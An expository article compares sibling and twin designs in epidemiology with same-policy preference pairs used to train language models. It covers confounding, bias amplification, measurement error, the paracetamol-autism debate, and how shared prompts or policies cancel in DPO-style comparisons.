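# Within-pair comparison as confounder control in preference data

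## What do sibling studies and preference pairs have in common?

In preference data, a person, or a language model acting as judge, compares two replies to the same request and marks one as better. Developers train language models on many thousands of these marks so that the models learn to give the preferred kind of reply. But a better reply usually differs from a worse one in several ways at once. It may be more accurate, but it may also be longer, have more bullet points and come from a different model. The mark does not record which of these differences led to the choice, so a model in training can learn to use bullet points instead of learning to be accurate.

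Epidemiologists, who study the causes of health and disease in populations, have long worked on a similar problem, and one way they address it is by comparing siblings. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same home, so these can't explain why one child fell ill and the other did not. Some preference pairs are similar because the same model wrote both replies.

### Confounding, and how a sibling removes it

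A confounder is a factor that influences or is correlated with both the feature under study and the outcome, so that the two are correlated even where neither causes the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that smoking in pregnancy lowers a baby's weight by 150 grams, and that poverty lowers it by 200 grams whether or not the mother smokes. Babies of well-off non-smokers weigh 3,600 grams and babies of poor non-smokers weigh 3,400. Each income group has 1,000 pregnancies, and 100 of the well-off mothers smoke, while 400 of the poor mothers do.

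A researcher without income data compares the birth weights of smokers' and non-smokers' babies. The 500 smokers' babies average 3,290 grams and the 1,500 non-smokers' babies average 3,520, a gap of 230 grams. Smoking accounts for 150 of those grams. The other 80 are due to poverty, which also lowers birth weight and affects four in five of the smokers but two in five of the non-smokers. With income data, she could compare poor smokers with poor non-smokers, but the groups might differ in many other ways, and she cannot record them all.

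The researcher therefore looks for mothers who smoked in one pregnancy but not in another. Suppose a poor mother's babies weigh 3,250 grams with smoking and 3,400 without, and a well-off mother's weigh 3,450 and 3,600. The difference is 150 grams in both families, which is the true effect of smoking. Comparing siblings removes the effect of poverty, even if the researcher never measured it or thought of it.

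Juárez and Merlo (2013), in *Revisiting the Effect of Maternal Smoking during Pregnancy on Offspring Birthweight*, did such a study using the Swedish birth register. Their conventional analysis covered 677,922 births. Their sibling analysis covered 62,941 children of 28,768 mothers who had smoked in at least one pregnancy but not in another. Smoking one to nine cigarettes a day throughout pregnancy was associated with a birthweight 221 grams lower in the conventional analysis and 162 grams lower in the sibling analysis. For heavier smoking, the differences were 303 and 226 grams, though the sibling estimate comes from only 189 exposed children and has a confidence interval of 179 to 274 grams.

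Juárez and Merlo concluded that smoking does reduce birth weight, but that unknown characteristics of the mothers had inflated the conventional estimate. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of family-based methods, likewise uses the difference between the sibling and population estimates to indicate how much confounding there was. This usual interpretation is reasonable but can be wrong, because errors in recording who smoked can also make the two estimates differ.

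How much a pair shares depends on the kind of pair. Identical twins share the whole genome they were born with, while comparing other siblings normally accounts for only half of the genetic variation (Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues, 2024, *Familial confounding or measurement error?*). Children of one mother also share whatever is stable about her, such as her personality. These are shared confounders, which take the same value for both members of a pair. Matching controls for them even if nobody has measured them, as *Causal Effects in Twin Studies* (2020) states explicitly.

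Within-pair comparison does not remove confounders that differ between the two members. *Causal inference with observational data* gives the plausible example of a mother who is older in her second pregnancy and may also be less likely to smoke by then. The comparison then mixes any effect of her age on the baby with the effect of smoking, even though both children have the same mother.

### The family model

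The reasoning fits into one line of algebra. In Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025), *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison*, the standard model has this form, apart from small differences in notation:

Y_ij = a_i + bX_ij + e_ij

The index i identifies the family, and j is 1 or 2 for the two siblings. Y_ij is the outcome, here birth weight. X_ij is the exposure, 1 if the mother smoked during that pregnancy and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of the exposure. The family term a_i includes everything that raises or lowers both children's outcomes by the same amount, and e_ij includes everything else, such as influences specific to one child. In the invented example, a_i is 3,600 for a well-off family and 3,400 for a poor one, b is −150, and e_ij is always zero.

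Subtracting the second sibling's equation from the first's gives

Y_i1 − Y_i2 = b(X_i1 − X_i2) + (e_i1 − e_i2)

and a_i is gone. It was the same number in both equations, so its size makes no difference, and neither does the list of things that went into it. (Kristensen and colleagues subtract the family average instead of the other sibling. With two siblings per family this yields the same estimate of b.)

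Subtraction removes a_i only because a_i is added to the other terms. If smoking did more harm to the babies of undernourished mothers, b itself would depend on poverty, and subtraction would not remove that dependence. The e terms do not cancel. If they are correlated with the exposure, as the mother's age may be, the estimate of b is wrong, and pairing can make the error larger than it would be among unrelated children. Frisell and colleagues reported this result in 2012, and Kristensen and colleagues count it among the reasons for a more sober view of the design.

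### How developers make and use preference data

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every completion (every text it might return). Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of completion y given prompt x, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does. Completions are normally sampled at random from the policy, so a model given the same prompt twice tends to return two different answers.

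To make one item of preference data, developers obtain two completions of a prompt and ask a person or a model which is better. They ask for a comparison because comparing is easier than grading. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may be unable to tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

The standard model of such labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it, and in their setting it amounts to

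P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

where x is the prompt, y_1 and y_2 are the two completions, and r(x, y) is a score, the reward, that stands for how good completion y is as an answer to x. Nobody observes r directly. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two equally good completions each win half the time. A completion one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one three points ahead 95%. The true difference in quality between the two completions is the reward gap, and a small gap means a label not far from a coin toss.

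Developers can use the labels in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a network that scores a completion given its prompt. Training adjusts the network until differences between its scores predict the labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce completions with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, by minimising

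L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over the dataset, y_w is the winning completion and y_l is the losing one. The policy being trained is π_θ, where θ is its adjustable parameters. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it. Each ratio measures how much more probable a completion has become since training began. The loss falls when the winning completion's ratio rises relative to the losing one's.

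There is a step in the derivation of this formula that a reader of sibling studies will recognise. Rafailov and colleagues first express the reward of a completion through the policy that would be optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) sums over all possible completions of the prompt, which are far too many to enumerate. But it depends only on the prompt, which both completions share, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, just as a_i does. Rafailov and colleagues also state the general rule that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

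In this sense every preference pair is already a matched pair, with the prompt as the family. A prompt so easy that any answer to it is good adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect the label. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show that features of the prompt don't affect the label if their effect on the reward is additive, the same condition as in sibling studies, and then argue that it rarely is. Their example is conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. The type of task therefore still matters after the subtraction, because it changes how much a given difference in length affects the reward.

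### Pairs from one model and pairs from two

The two completions in a preference pair share a prompt, and whether they share anything else depends on where they come from. In a same-policy pair, both are sampled from the same model. The pair is also on-policy if that model is the one being trained. In a cross-policy pair, they come from two different models.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts several well-known datasets along these lines. Its single-model examples include the harmless-base part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model and tried to provoke harmful replies. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The base data contain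 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 in which workers picked the more helpful reply, and that same model generated all the replies.

HH-RLHF also includes some data that is not same-policy. Bai and colleagues collected a later portion of 22,000 comparisons with models they updated about weekly. They often used several models at once, so the two replies in a pair could come from different models. Treating all of HH-RLHF as single-model data is therefore a mistake, though perhaps a small one.

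BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, is also single-model. For its first release, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave about 7,700 provocative questions to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and sampled several answers to each. To get varied answers, they used a high sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes the sampling more random. Crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues used these data to help fine-tune Alpaca-7B itself, so the pairs were on-policy at the start of that training. For a developer who trains a different model on BeaverTails, the same pairs are only same-policy.

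Wang and colleagues built on-policy pairs in a setup they call "Self+RM". The model about to undergo DPO answers each prompt several times, and a reward model picks the best answer as the winner and the worst as the loser. The textbook version of DPO also draws both completions from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that many developers prefer to reuse public datasets. The completions then come from whichever models the dataset's makers had available.

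UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a cross-policy dataset. For each of about 64,000 instructions, Cui and colleagues drew four different models at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored all four answers, and the preferences are derived from those scores. They mixed models so that each writing style would appear at several levels of quality and style would not predict quality. They were trying to deal with confounding by varying the source of the text, whereas a same-policy design holds the source fixed.

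Chatbot Arena, a public website, is cross-policy for a different reason, since its purpose is to rank models against one another. Wang and colleagues report that its data comes from 20 models. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses data from a newer branch of the site for web development, where users still prompt two models whose names are hidden and vote for the result they prefer.

In the most extreme cross-policy datasets, the same two models supply every pair. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study a recipe in which a larger model always writes the winning completion and a smaller one from the same family always writes the loser, with no judge involved. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 also used this recipe. Any habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks is then correlated with the winning label throughout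 the dataset.

Older datasets can mix pairs from a single source with pairs from different sources. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) tallies OpenAI's summary comparisons by source. In 16,273 training pairs, both summaries come from one model, labelled sup2. Another 1,748 pairs compare a sup2 summary with one from a different model, and 18,065 compare a sup2 summary with a reference summary written by a person.

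The source of a completion can be a confounder. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. Seven models wrote the descriptions in its larger part, and the two descriptions in each pair come from different models. A simple classifier that used only the words of a description identified the model that wrote it 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Yang and colleagues then predicted the human choices using only the lengths of the two descriptions and the identities of the models that wrote them, and scored 65.8 out of 100. Judge models with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, scored about 67, even when they had the video and its soundtrack.

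Generator identity, meaning which model wrote the text, thus plays roughly the role that poverty played in the smoking example, because it is associated with both the style of a description and the label. The analogy is imperfect, since the models that win more often may write better descriptions, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that people chose by style alone. But a predictor can evidently do about as well as the trained judges without checking anything against the video. In EmoPrefer, the two descriptions always come from different models, so, as Yang and colleagues put it, "the cue never cancels out". In a same-policy pair, one model writes both texts, so by definition its identity cannot be used to predict which one wins. Length and formatting may still differ within the pair, because they can vary between two samples from the same model.

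### Has anyone made the comparison before?

No known research paper compares same-policy pairs with siblings or twins, though someone may have done so in a blog post or on a forum. The parts of the idea have been published separately, and a few authors have come close to making the comparison.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closest on the theory. They treat prompts and completions as treatments in the medical sense and ask when preference labels support causal conclusions. But they focus mostly on a confounder that comes from the user. For example, a medical expert asks more technical questions than a layperson and also likes more technical answers, so the user's expertise affects both the choice of prompt and the choice of winner. They allow the two completions to come from different policies and do not develop the case where both come from one policy as a form of matching.

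*EAVer* (2026) builds 794 preference pairs for a system that checks the factual claims in long texts. Two independent runs would differ in the number of searches, the documents found, the length of the notes and much else, so each pair comes from a single run that ended in a wrong verdict. The original run is the losing completion, and the same run with the verdict corrected is the winner. Tokens common to both versions cancel in the comparison. The two completions in each pair are much more alike than two ordinary samples from one model, and closer to identical twins than to siblings.

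Research on preference data has also begun to use the vocabulary of confounding. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) uses the term "per-pair confounding" for cases where the difference between two completions comes from which models wrote them rather than from the quality the data should teach. Its method scores each pair and discards those in which the intended quality explains too little of the difference. None of this work draws on what epidemiologists have learned about matched pairs, including how matching can go wrong.

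The link between the two fields is an argument by analogy until someone tests it. The algebra of subtraction is certainly the same in both, but whether completions resemble siblings in the ways that matter is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments were run for other purposes. If completions from one policy are like siblings, it remains to be shown whether their shared traits cancel and what drawbacks that has.

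## When does comparing siblings make bias worse?

Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012), in *Sibling comparison designs*, used algebra and simulations to show when a sibling estimate is further from the truth than one from unrelated children. Confounders that differ between siblings can bias the sibling estimate more than the unrelated one, and random errors in recording the exposure shrink the sibling estimate more. Both problems grow as siblings become more alike in their exposure.

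### Confounders that siblings do not fully share

A mother who smokes in her first pregnancy and stops before her second probably has a reason, perhaps a new partner or a health scare, and that reason may also affect the second baby's weight. Comparing the two children does not separate its effect from the effect of smoking.

To put a number on this, add a confounder C to the family model:

Y_ij = a_i + bX_ij + gC_ij + e_ij

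X_ij = kC_ij + u_ij

Here g is the effect of the confounder on the outcome, k is its effect on the exposure, and u_ij is everything else that influences the exposure. We treat X as a quantity, such as cigarettes a day, and scale X and C to each have a variance of 1, so k is also the correlation between the confounder and the exposure. The within-pair correlations ρ_X and ρ_C measure how alike siblings are on the exposure and on the confounder.

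A researcher who has no data on C and compares unrelated children gets b plus a bias. The bias is g multiplied by the average rise in C for each unit of X, which is the covariance of X and C divided by the variance of X. On these scales that is k. Leaving aside any bias from a_i,

unpaired bias = gk

Within pairs, the same rule applies to differences. If two siblings each have variance 1 and correlation ρ on some variable, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ). The difference in exposure therefore has variance 2(1 − ρ_X). Its covariance with the difference in the confounder is k × 2(1 − ρ_C), because u has nothing to do with C. Dividing the covariance by the variance and multiplying by g gives

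within-pair bias = gk × (1 − ρ_C)/(1 − ρ_X)

Pairing multiplies the bias by (1 − ρ_C)/(1 − ρ_X), where ρ_C and ρ_X are the correlations between siblings on the confounder and the exposure. If siblings correlate at 0.2 on the confounder and 0.8 on the exposure, the factor is 0.8/0.2, and the bias is four times as large. If they correlate at 0.9 on the confounder and 0.5 on the exposure, the factor is 0.1/0.5, and pairing removes four-fifths of the bias. When the two correlations are equal, pairing doesn't change the bias.

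| Within-pair correlation of the confounder | Exposure correlation 0.2 | Exposure correlation 0.5 | Exposure correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With invented values of b = 0.3, g = 0.5 and k = 0.4, the unpaired estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The sibling estimate is 1.1 in the bad case and 0.34 in the good one. The researcher can't tell from her data which case she is in, because she can calculate ρ_X but has no measurements of C. She can only argue about how similar siblings are likely to be on C.

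The derivation assumes that all effects are linear and add up, and that b is the same in every family. It also assumes that one sibling's exposure and confounder don't affect the other sibling, and that X is recorded without error. If the exposure or outcome is yes-or-no, the exact factor changes, though Frisell and colleagues report the same general pattern.

The formula also leaves out the bias that pairing is meant to remove. The family term, a_i, usually biases the unpaired estimate, and pairing removes all of that bias. Whether pairing helps overall depends on how this bias compares with the bias from C. If both push the estimate in the same direction and pairing multiplies the bias from C by four, pairing reduces the total bias only when the bias from the family term is more than three times the unpaired bias from C.

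The enlarged bias can also hide a real effect, because g or k may be negative. *Association of caesarean delivery with offspring health outcomes*, a meta-analysis with a simulation, gives a possible example. It concludes that sibling comparisons may underestimate the links between caesarean birth and later illness, because they adjust too little for confounders such as the mother's age, which differs between births. It recommends large ordinary cohorts over sibling designs for this question. That advice assumes that the shared confounding in those cohorts is small, which is hard to check without a sibling comparison.

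### Why removing variation can enlarge a bias

People's exposures vary for many reasons, most of which don't bias a study. One family may smoke more than another because it lives near a shop that sells cheap cigarettes. If the shop has no other connection with birth weight, the variation it causes is useful because it resembles random assignment. Comparing siblings removes this variation along with the effects of poverty. The confounders that siblings don't share remain, and they account for a larger part of the remaining variation in smoking.

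In the example with the factor of four, the confounder explains k², or 16%, of the variation in exposure among unrelated children, but 64% of the variation in the difference between siblings. With those two correlations, k can be at most 0.5. At that value the confounder would explain 100% of the variation in the difference, so siblings would differ in exposure only because they differed on the confounder. The most extreme enlargements can therefore occur only when the confounder is modestly correlated with the exposure among unrelated people, and a researcher who looks for strong confounders in the whole population could easily miss one like this.

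The computer scientist Judea Pearl described the general phenomenon in 2010 and called it bias amplification. If a variable Z influences the exposure, has no other route to the outcome, and explains a share s of the variation in exposure, then adjusting for Z multiplies any remaining confounding bias by 1/(1 − s). The effect is also called Z-bias, after the usual letter for such a variable. For a confounder that siblings do not share, ρ_C is zero and the sibling formula becomes 1/(1 − ρ_X). This is Pearl's factor with the family as Z, because ρ_X is the share of the variation in exposure that comes from the family.

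The risk depends on how much the exposure varies between siblings, and why. A woman with a chronic illness tends to take the same drug in every pregnancy, so ρ_X is high, and the few who change treatment may well have a medical reason. Use of a drug for an occasional infection varies more from one pregnancy to the next, and more of that variation is due to chance.

### Errors in the recorded exposure

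Random error in the recorded exposure also differs between siblings, and pairing concentrates it in the same way. Suppose the recorded exposure is X* = X + m, where X is the true exposure and m is random error unrelated to anything else, including the sibling's error. Let the reliability, L, be the share of the variance of X* that comes from X. Let r be the correlation between siblings' recorded exposures, and rescale X* to have variance 1.

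Among unrelated people, the true exposure accounts for a share L of the recorded variation, so the estimated effect is bL. Between siblings, the recorded difference has variance 2(1 − r). The errors contribute 2(1 − L) of this, which leaves 2(L − r) for the true difference. The estimate is therefore

within-pair estimate = b × (L − r)/(1 − r)

With a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, a true effect of 0.3 shrinks to 0.21 among unrelated people and to 0.15 within pairs. If the reliability is 0.9 and the correlation is 0.8, as it might be for identical twins, the ordinary estimate is 90% of the true effect and the twin estimate is half of it. When the reliability equals the correlation, the twin estimate is zero, because the siblings' true exposures are identical and every recorded difference between them is measurement error.

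A researcher who sees the estimate fall from 0.21 to 0.15 would normally conclude that family confounding had inflated the first figure. Gustavson and colleagues measured how often this mistake would happen. They simulated populations in which the exposure had a true effect of 0.3 on the outcome and there was no confounding. From each population they drew 500 samples of 500, 2,000 or 5,000 sibling pairs. They added random error to the exposure, so that error made up 0% to 40% of its variance, and in the main analyses they set the recorded within-pair correlation between 0.2 and 0.6. The outcome was an answer on a five-point scale.

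They then fitted the standard sibling model, which predicts each person's outcome from their own exposure and the family's average exposure. Researchers often interpret an effect of the family average as a sign of confounding. Here the true family effect was zero, but with a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, about 90% of samples showed an effect at p < 0.05 and about 30% at p < 0.001. The family average predicts the outcome because a brother's recorded exposure contains information about his sister's true exposure that her own faulty record lacks.

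A larger study makes this worse. Gustavson and colleagues point out that with more pairs, a researcher is more likely to detect a weakened true effect and also more likely to detect confounding that does not exist. Small studies can instead be inconclusive. Frisell (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, discusses a study of smoking in pregnancy and autism in which the sibling estimate could neither confirm nor refute the full-cohort result.

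Errors in measuring the outcome are less of a problem here. When Gustavson and colleagues used an imperfect measure of the outcome and a perfect measure of the exposure, the ordinary and sibling estimates shrank equally, and no false family effect appeared.

In the Swedish smoking study by Juárez and Merlo, the estimated effect of light smoking fell from 221 to 162 grams within families, but a small amount of measurement error could explain this drop. If recorded smoking correlated at 0.6 between siblings, which is a guess, the formula shows that a reliability of about 0.85 would produce the entire drop without any confounding. This estimate is rough because smoking categories do not have the simple additive errors that the formula assumes.

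For some exposures, researchers can check whether measurement error explains a weaker association among siblings. Morin, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring*, studied about two million children in Sweden and Denmark. Children whose mothers had a body mass index of 30 received autism diagnoses at 1.5 times the rate of children whose mothers had an index of 22, but the association weakened among siblings. A mother's weight is usually similar from one pregnancy to the next, so even small errors in measuring it could weaken the association. Swedish clinics weighed the women, while Danish women reported their own weight. If errors explained the weaker association, it should have weakened more in Denmark. Morin and colleagues saw no marked differences between the countries' results at any stage, which is some evidence that errors weren't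 the main cause.

### Twins, schooling and a second measurement

Economists had the same argument about schooling and wages. People who stay in school longer earn more, but they may also be more able or come from richer homes. Comparing identical twins who had different amounts of schooling is meant to isolate the effect of schooling. In 1979 the economist Zvi Griliches surveyed this kind of research and warned that errors in reported schooling matter more in comparisons within families, and that whatever made one brother study longer may also have affected his wages.

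In a 1994 study, Orley Ashenfelter and Alan Krueger addressed these errors by interviewing identical twins at a twins festival in Ohio and asking each person about their own schooling and their twin's. This gave them two reports of each pair's difference in schooling. If the mistakes in the two reports are unrelated, the covariance between the reported differences reflects only the true difference. Dividing the covariance of one report with the twins' wage difference by the covariance of the two reports therefore recovers b. Ashenfelter and Krueger estimated that a year of schooling raises wages by 12 to 16%, more than earlier studies had found. They concluded that differences in ability had not inflated ordinary estimates, but that reporting errors had lowered estimates based on twins.

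John Bound and Gary Solon replied in 1999 that researchers also needed to explain why the twins differed in schooling. Identical twins can differ in birth weight and temperament, for instance, and if such differences affect both schooling and wages, a twin study may be as biased as a study of unrelated people.

Correcting for errors doesn't remove bias from unshared confounding, and it can make the estimate worse. Errors shrink the whole within-pair estimate, including any bias in it, and the correction restores both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of school adds 8% to wages, that unshared confounding adds another 5 percentage points within pairs, and that errors shrink the total to 60% of its size. The uncorrected estimate is 7.8%, which is close to the true effect only because the two biases nearly cancel, and the correction raises it to 13%.

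Averaging two measurements is simpler than Ashenfelter and Krueger's remedy, but it only partly corrects the bias. In the case with a reliability of 0.7 and a within-pair correlation of 0.4, averaging two independent measurements raises the reliability to 0.82. It also raises the within-pair correlation to 0.47, because the average contains less noise. The within-pair estimate then preserves two-thirds of the true effect, up from half. Neither method works if people repeat the same mistake each time they are asked.

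### Adjusting for a measured confounder

The remedy for unshared confounding is to measure the confounder, or something close to it, and adjust for it. With a perfect measure the bias disappears, with or without pairing. Most measures are imperfect, and the algebra above can be extended to show what an imperfect one achieves. Let B be the bias before adjustment, s the share of the variation in exposure that the confounder explains, and λ the reliability of the measurement. The remaining bias is

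B × (1 − λ)/(1 − sλ)

Suppose the measurement has a reliability of 0.8 in the example where pairing multiplied the bias by four. Among unrelated people, B is 0.2 and s is 0.16, so adjustment cuts the bias to about 0.05. For siblings, the formula uses the values for differences, so B is 0.8 and s is 0.64. The reliability of the measured difference is 0.76 if the errors are independent, which leaves a bias of 0.37. Adjustment more than halves the bias in the sibling estimate, but that estimate goes from four times as biased as the unpaired one to eight times.

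Measurement errors shared by both siblings cancel out. If a mother overstates her fevers by the same amount in both pregnancies, the measured difference is still exact. Adjustment then removes all the bias within pairs, though it leaves some in the unpaired estimate. A researcher adjusting a sibling study therefore does best with a measurement whose errors are the same for both siblings. She also has to enter the covariate as a difference between siblings, or include its family average. If she includes the family average of the exposure but only the individual value of the covariate, she can create a spurious association even when the exposure has no effect.

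### Paracetamol in pregnancy

In September 2025 President Donald Trump advised pregnant women not to take the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) because of a suspected link with autism. Some of the main evidence against that link comes from comparing siblings, and the dispute over this evidence involves most of the difficulties above.

The best-known study, *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism* (Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues, 2024), used Swedish records of 2,480,797 children born between 1995 and 2019. The records showed that the mothers of 7.5% of these children had used acetaminophen during pregnancy. After adjustment for measured confounders, the exposed children were diagnosed with autism at 1.05 times the rate of the others and with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at 1.07 times the rate. Among full siblings, both ratios were 0.98,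 with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04 for autism and 0.94 to 1.02 for ADHD. Ahlqvist and colleagues attributed the associations in the full cohort to familial confounding.

Bauer and Swan (2024), in *Response to Transmitter on Ahlqvist et al. APAP and neurodevelopment Cohort Study*, disagreed. They noted that about half of pregnant women worldwide take the drug at some point, and that several Swedish studies had found the same, including some that tested for it in the body. If the records missed most users, many of the "unexposed" children had been exposed. They added, citing Frisell, that such errors weaken a sibling comparison more than a comparison in the full cohort. They also objected that a sibling design removes shared factors through which the drug might act. This objection seems weaker, because pairing could remove a change the drug caused in one pregnancy only if that change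 were also present in the other.

Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues (2024), who ran the Swedish study, accepted in *Author response to SHS & AB* that errors can cause more bias in sibling analyses, and that a null result among siblings does not by itself prove confounding. But they defended their exposure figure. Scandinavian women are advised to avoid painkillers in pregnancy unless they need them, and in one Copenhagen cohort use fell from 37% in the three months before pregnancy to 6% in the first trimester. They also argued that severe errors should have lowered their unadjusted estimates, which were similar to those of earlier studies. This argument is not decisive, because stronger confounding in the Swedish data could have offset this effect. Their best defence was a separate analysis of how much misreporting would produce the result. They concluded that misreporting by even most mothers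 would not explain the drop among siblings.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the mothers took the drug, but the records identified only 7.5% of all mothers as users and never listed a non-user as one. Then 46% of the children recorded as unexposed had actually been exposed, and the full cohort would show only 54% of any true effect. Suppose also, as a pure guess, that a woman who took the drug in one pregnancy had a 70% chance of taking it in another. Among siblings of children recorded as exposed, two-thirds of those recorded as unexposed would actually have been exposed, and the sibling comparison would show only a third of the true effect.

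If the cohort ratios of 1.05 and 1.07 were entirely causal, the siblings would then show about 1.03 for autism and 1.04 for ADHD. The Swedish interval for autism includes 1.03, but the one for ADHD ends at 1.02. On these pessimistic assumptions, poor records could explain the autism result but would not easily explain the ADHD one. Either way, the cohort association is small. Ahlqvist and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured confounder associated with both the drug and the diagnosis by a risk ratio of only 1.28 could explain all of the autism association.

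Birth order may also have biased the sibling comparison in a study of two million births in Taiwan. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the association between prescriptions for the drug and ADHD or autism disappeared in the overall sibling analysis. But when only the older sibling was exposed, the exposed child had 1.33 times the rate of ADHD and 1.75 times the rate of autism. When only the younger sibling was exposed, the ratios were 0.75 and 0.74. Older siblings in these data probably had more diagnoses for some reason other than the drug, since it is unlikely to harm older children and protect younger ones. That would make birth order an unshared confounder.

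If being the older sibling and being exposed to the drug each multiply the rate by a constant, we can calculate both constants for each disorder from its pair of ratios. For ADHD, the factor is 1.33 for birth order and 1.00 for the drug. For autism, the factors are 1.54 and 1.14, and the interval for the drug's factor is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 if we treat the two groups of families as independent. The Taiwanese results are therefore compatible with the drug having no effect. But unless the researchers adjust for birth order, an overall sibling estimate depends on exposed children being the older sibling about as often as the younger.

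*Prenatal Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) Use and the Risk of Autism* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Hong Kong health records from 2001 to 2023. It reports ratios among siblings of 1.00 for autism (0.91 to 1.11) and 1.01 for ADHD (0.93 to 1.08). It also reports a positive association for use before pregnancy, when the drug could not have reached the child. This suggests that women who take the drug differ in some way from those who don't, and this evidence does not depend on how much an estimate shrinks among siblings. The evidence isn't conclusive, since women who take the drug before pregnancy are probably more likely to take it during pregnancy too.

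Some evidence still supports a link between paracetamol and ADHD. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a systematic review from May 2026, includes research that measured the drug in umbilical cord blood and found that the odds of an ADHD diagnosis were 2.25 to 2.86 times as high in exposed children. A blood test doesn't depend on mothers remembering what they took, but a sample taken at birth reflects only recent use, and the research compared unrelated children. The same review reports that mothers with a higher genetic risk of ADHD were somewhat more likely to take the drug late in pregnancy, which could cause familial confounding.

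By late 2026 the evidence leaned against a causal link. Dolan (2026) describes, in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, a review in which the apparent risks shrank once the reviewers set aside lower-quality studies. How far this settles the matter depends on whether the better-rated studies also recorded use accurately. Ahlqvist, Lee and Chiu (2026), two of whom worked on the Swedish study, write in *Sibling Comparisons to Account for Confounding* that the sibling design "rests on strong assumptions". A sibling study that tested each mother's blood repeatedly in every pregnancy would address both forgotten doses and family confounding, but it would still need to account for the fever or pain that led her to take the drug in one pregnancy and not the other.

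## Which parts of the sibling design carry over to completions?

Two completions sampled from one model share that model's tendencies, much as two siblings share their mother's circumstances. Cho (2024) makes a similar argument in his university course notes, *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*. He treats style as influencing both an answer's wording and its rating, and notes that two answers sampled from the same trained model would largely share their style. Training on comparisons between such answers should therefore favour content. Cho explains this through randomised trials and reweighting rather than matched pairs, and he gives no figures for how much style the two answers share.

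Written out in full, the correspondence looks like this:

| Sibling study | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Family | A prompt together with a policy |
| Sibling | One completion |
| Exposure, such as smoking | The quality the data should teach, such as accuracy |
| Outcome, such as birth weight | The annotator's judgement |
| Shared confounder, such as poverty | The difficulty of the prompt, or the policy's usual length and format |
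| Unshared confounder, such as the mother's age at each birth | Length or format that varies from sample to sample |
| Unrelated children | A cross-policy pair |

As in a sibling study, researchers comparing two completions don't have to list what the pair shares, but the two must differ in exposure, which here means the trait being studied. Sjölander, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies*, liken twins with different exposures to a matched pair. If two answers are equally accurate, comparing them doesn't show how much the annotator values accuracy.

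### How much two samples share

Take any feature of a completion that can be expressed as a number, such as its word count, and write it as

feature = prompt part + policy part + sample part

The prompt part is the average for that prompt over all policies. The policy part is this policy's average on the prompt minus the prompt part. The sample part is the remainder, which comes from random sampling. For example, if answers to a prompt average 300 words, one model's answers to it average 380, and one of that model's answers has 350, then the three parts of that answer's length are 300, 80 and −30.

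Subtracting one completion from another removes the parts they share. Completions of different prompts by different policies share no parts, so nothing cancels. In a cross-policy pair, where only the prompt is shared, the prompt part cancels and the policy and sample parts remain. In a same-policy pair, where the prompt and policy are both shared, only the sample parts remain.

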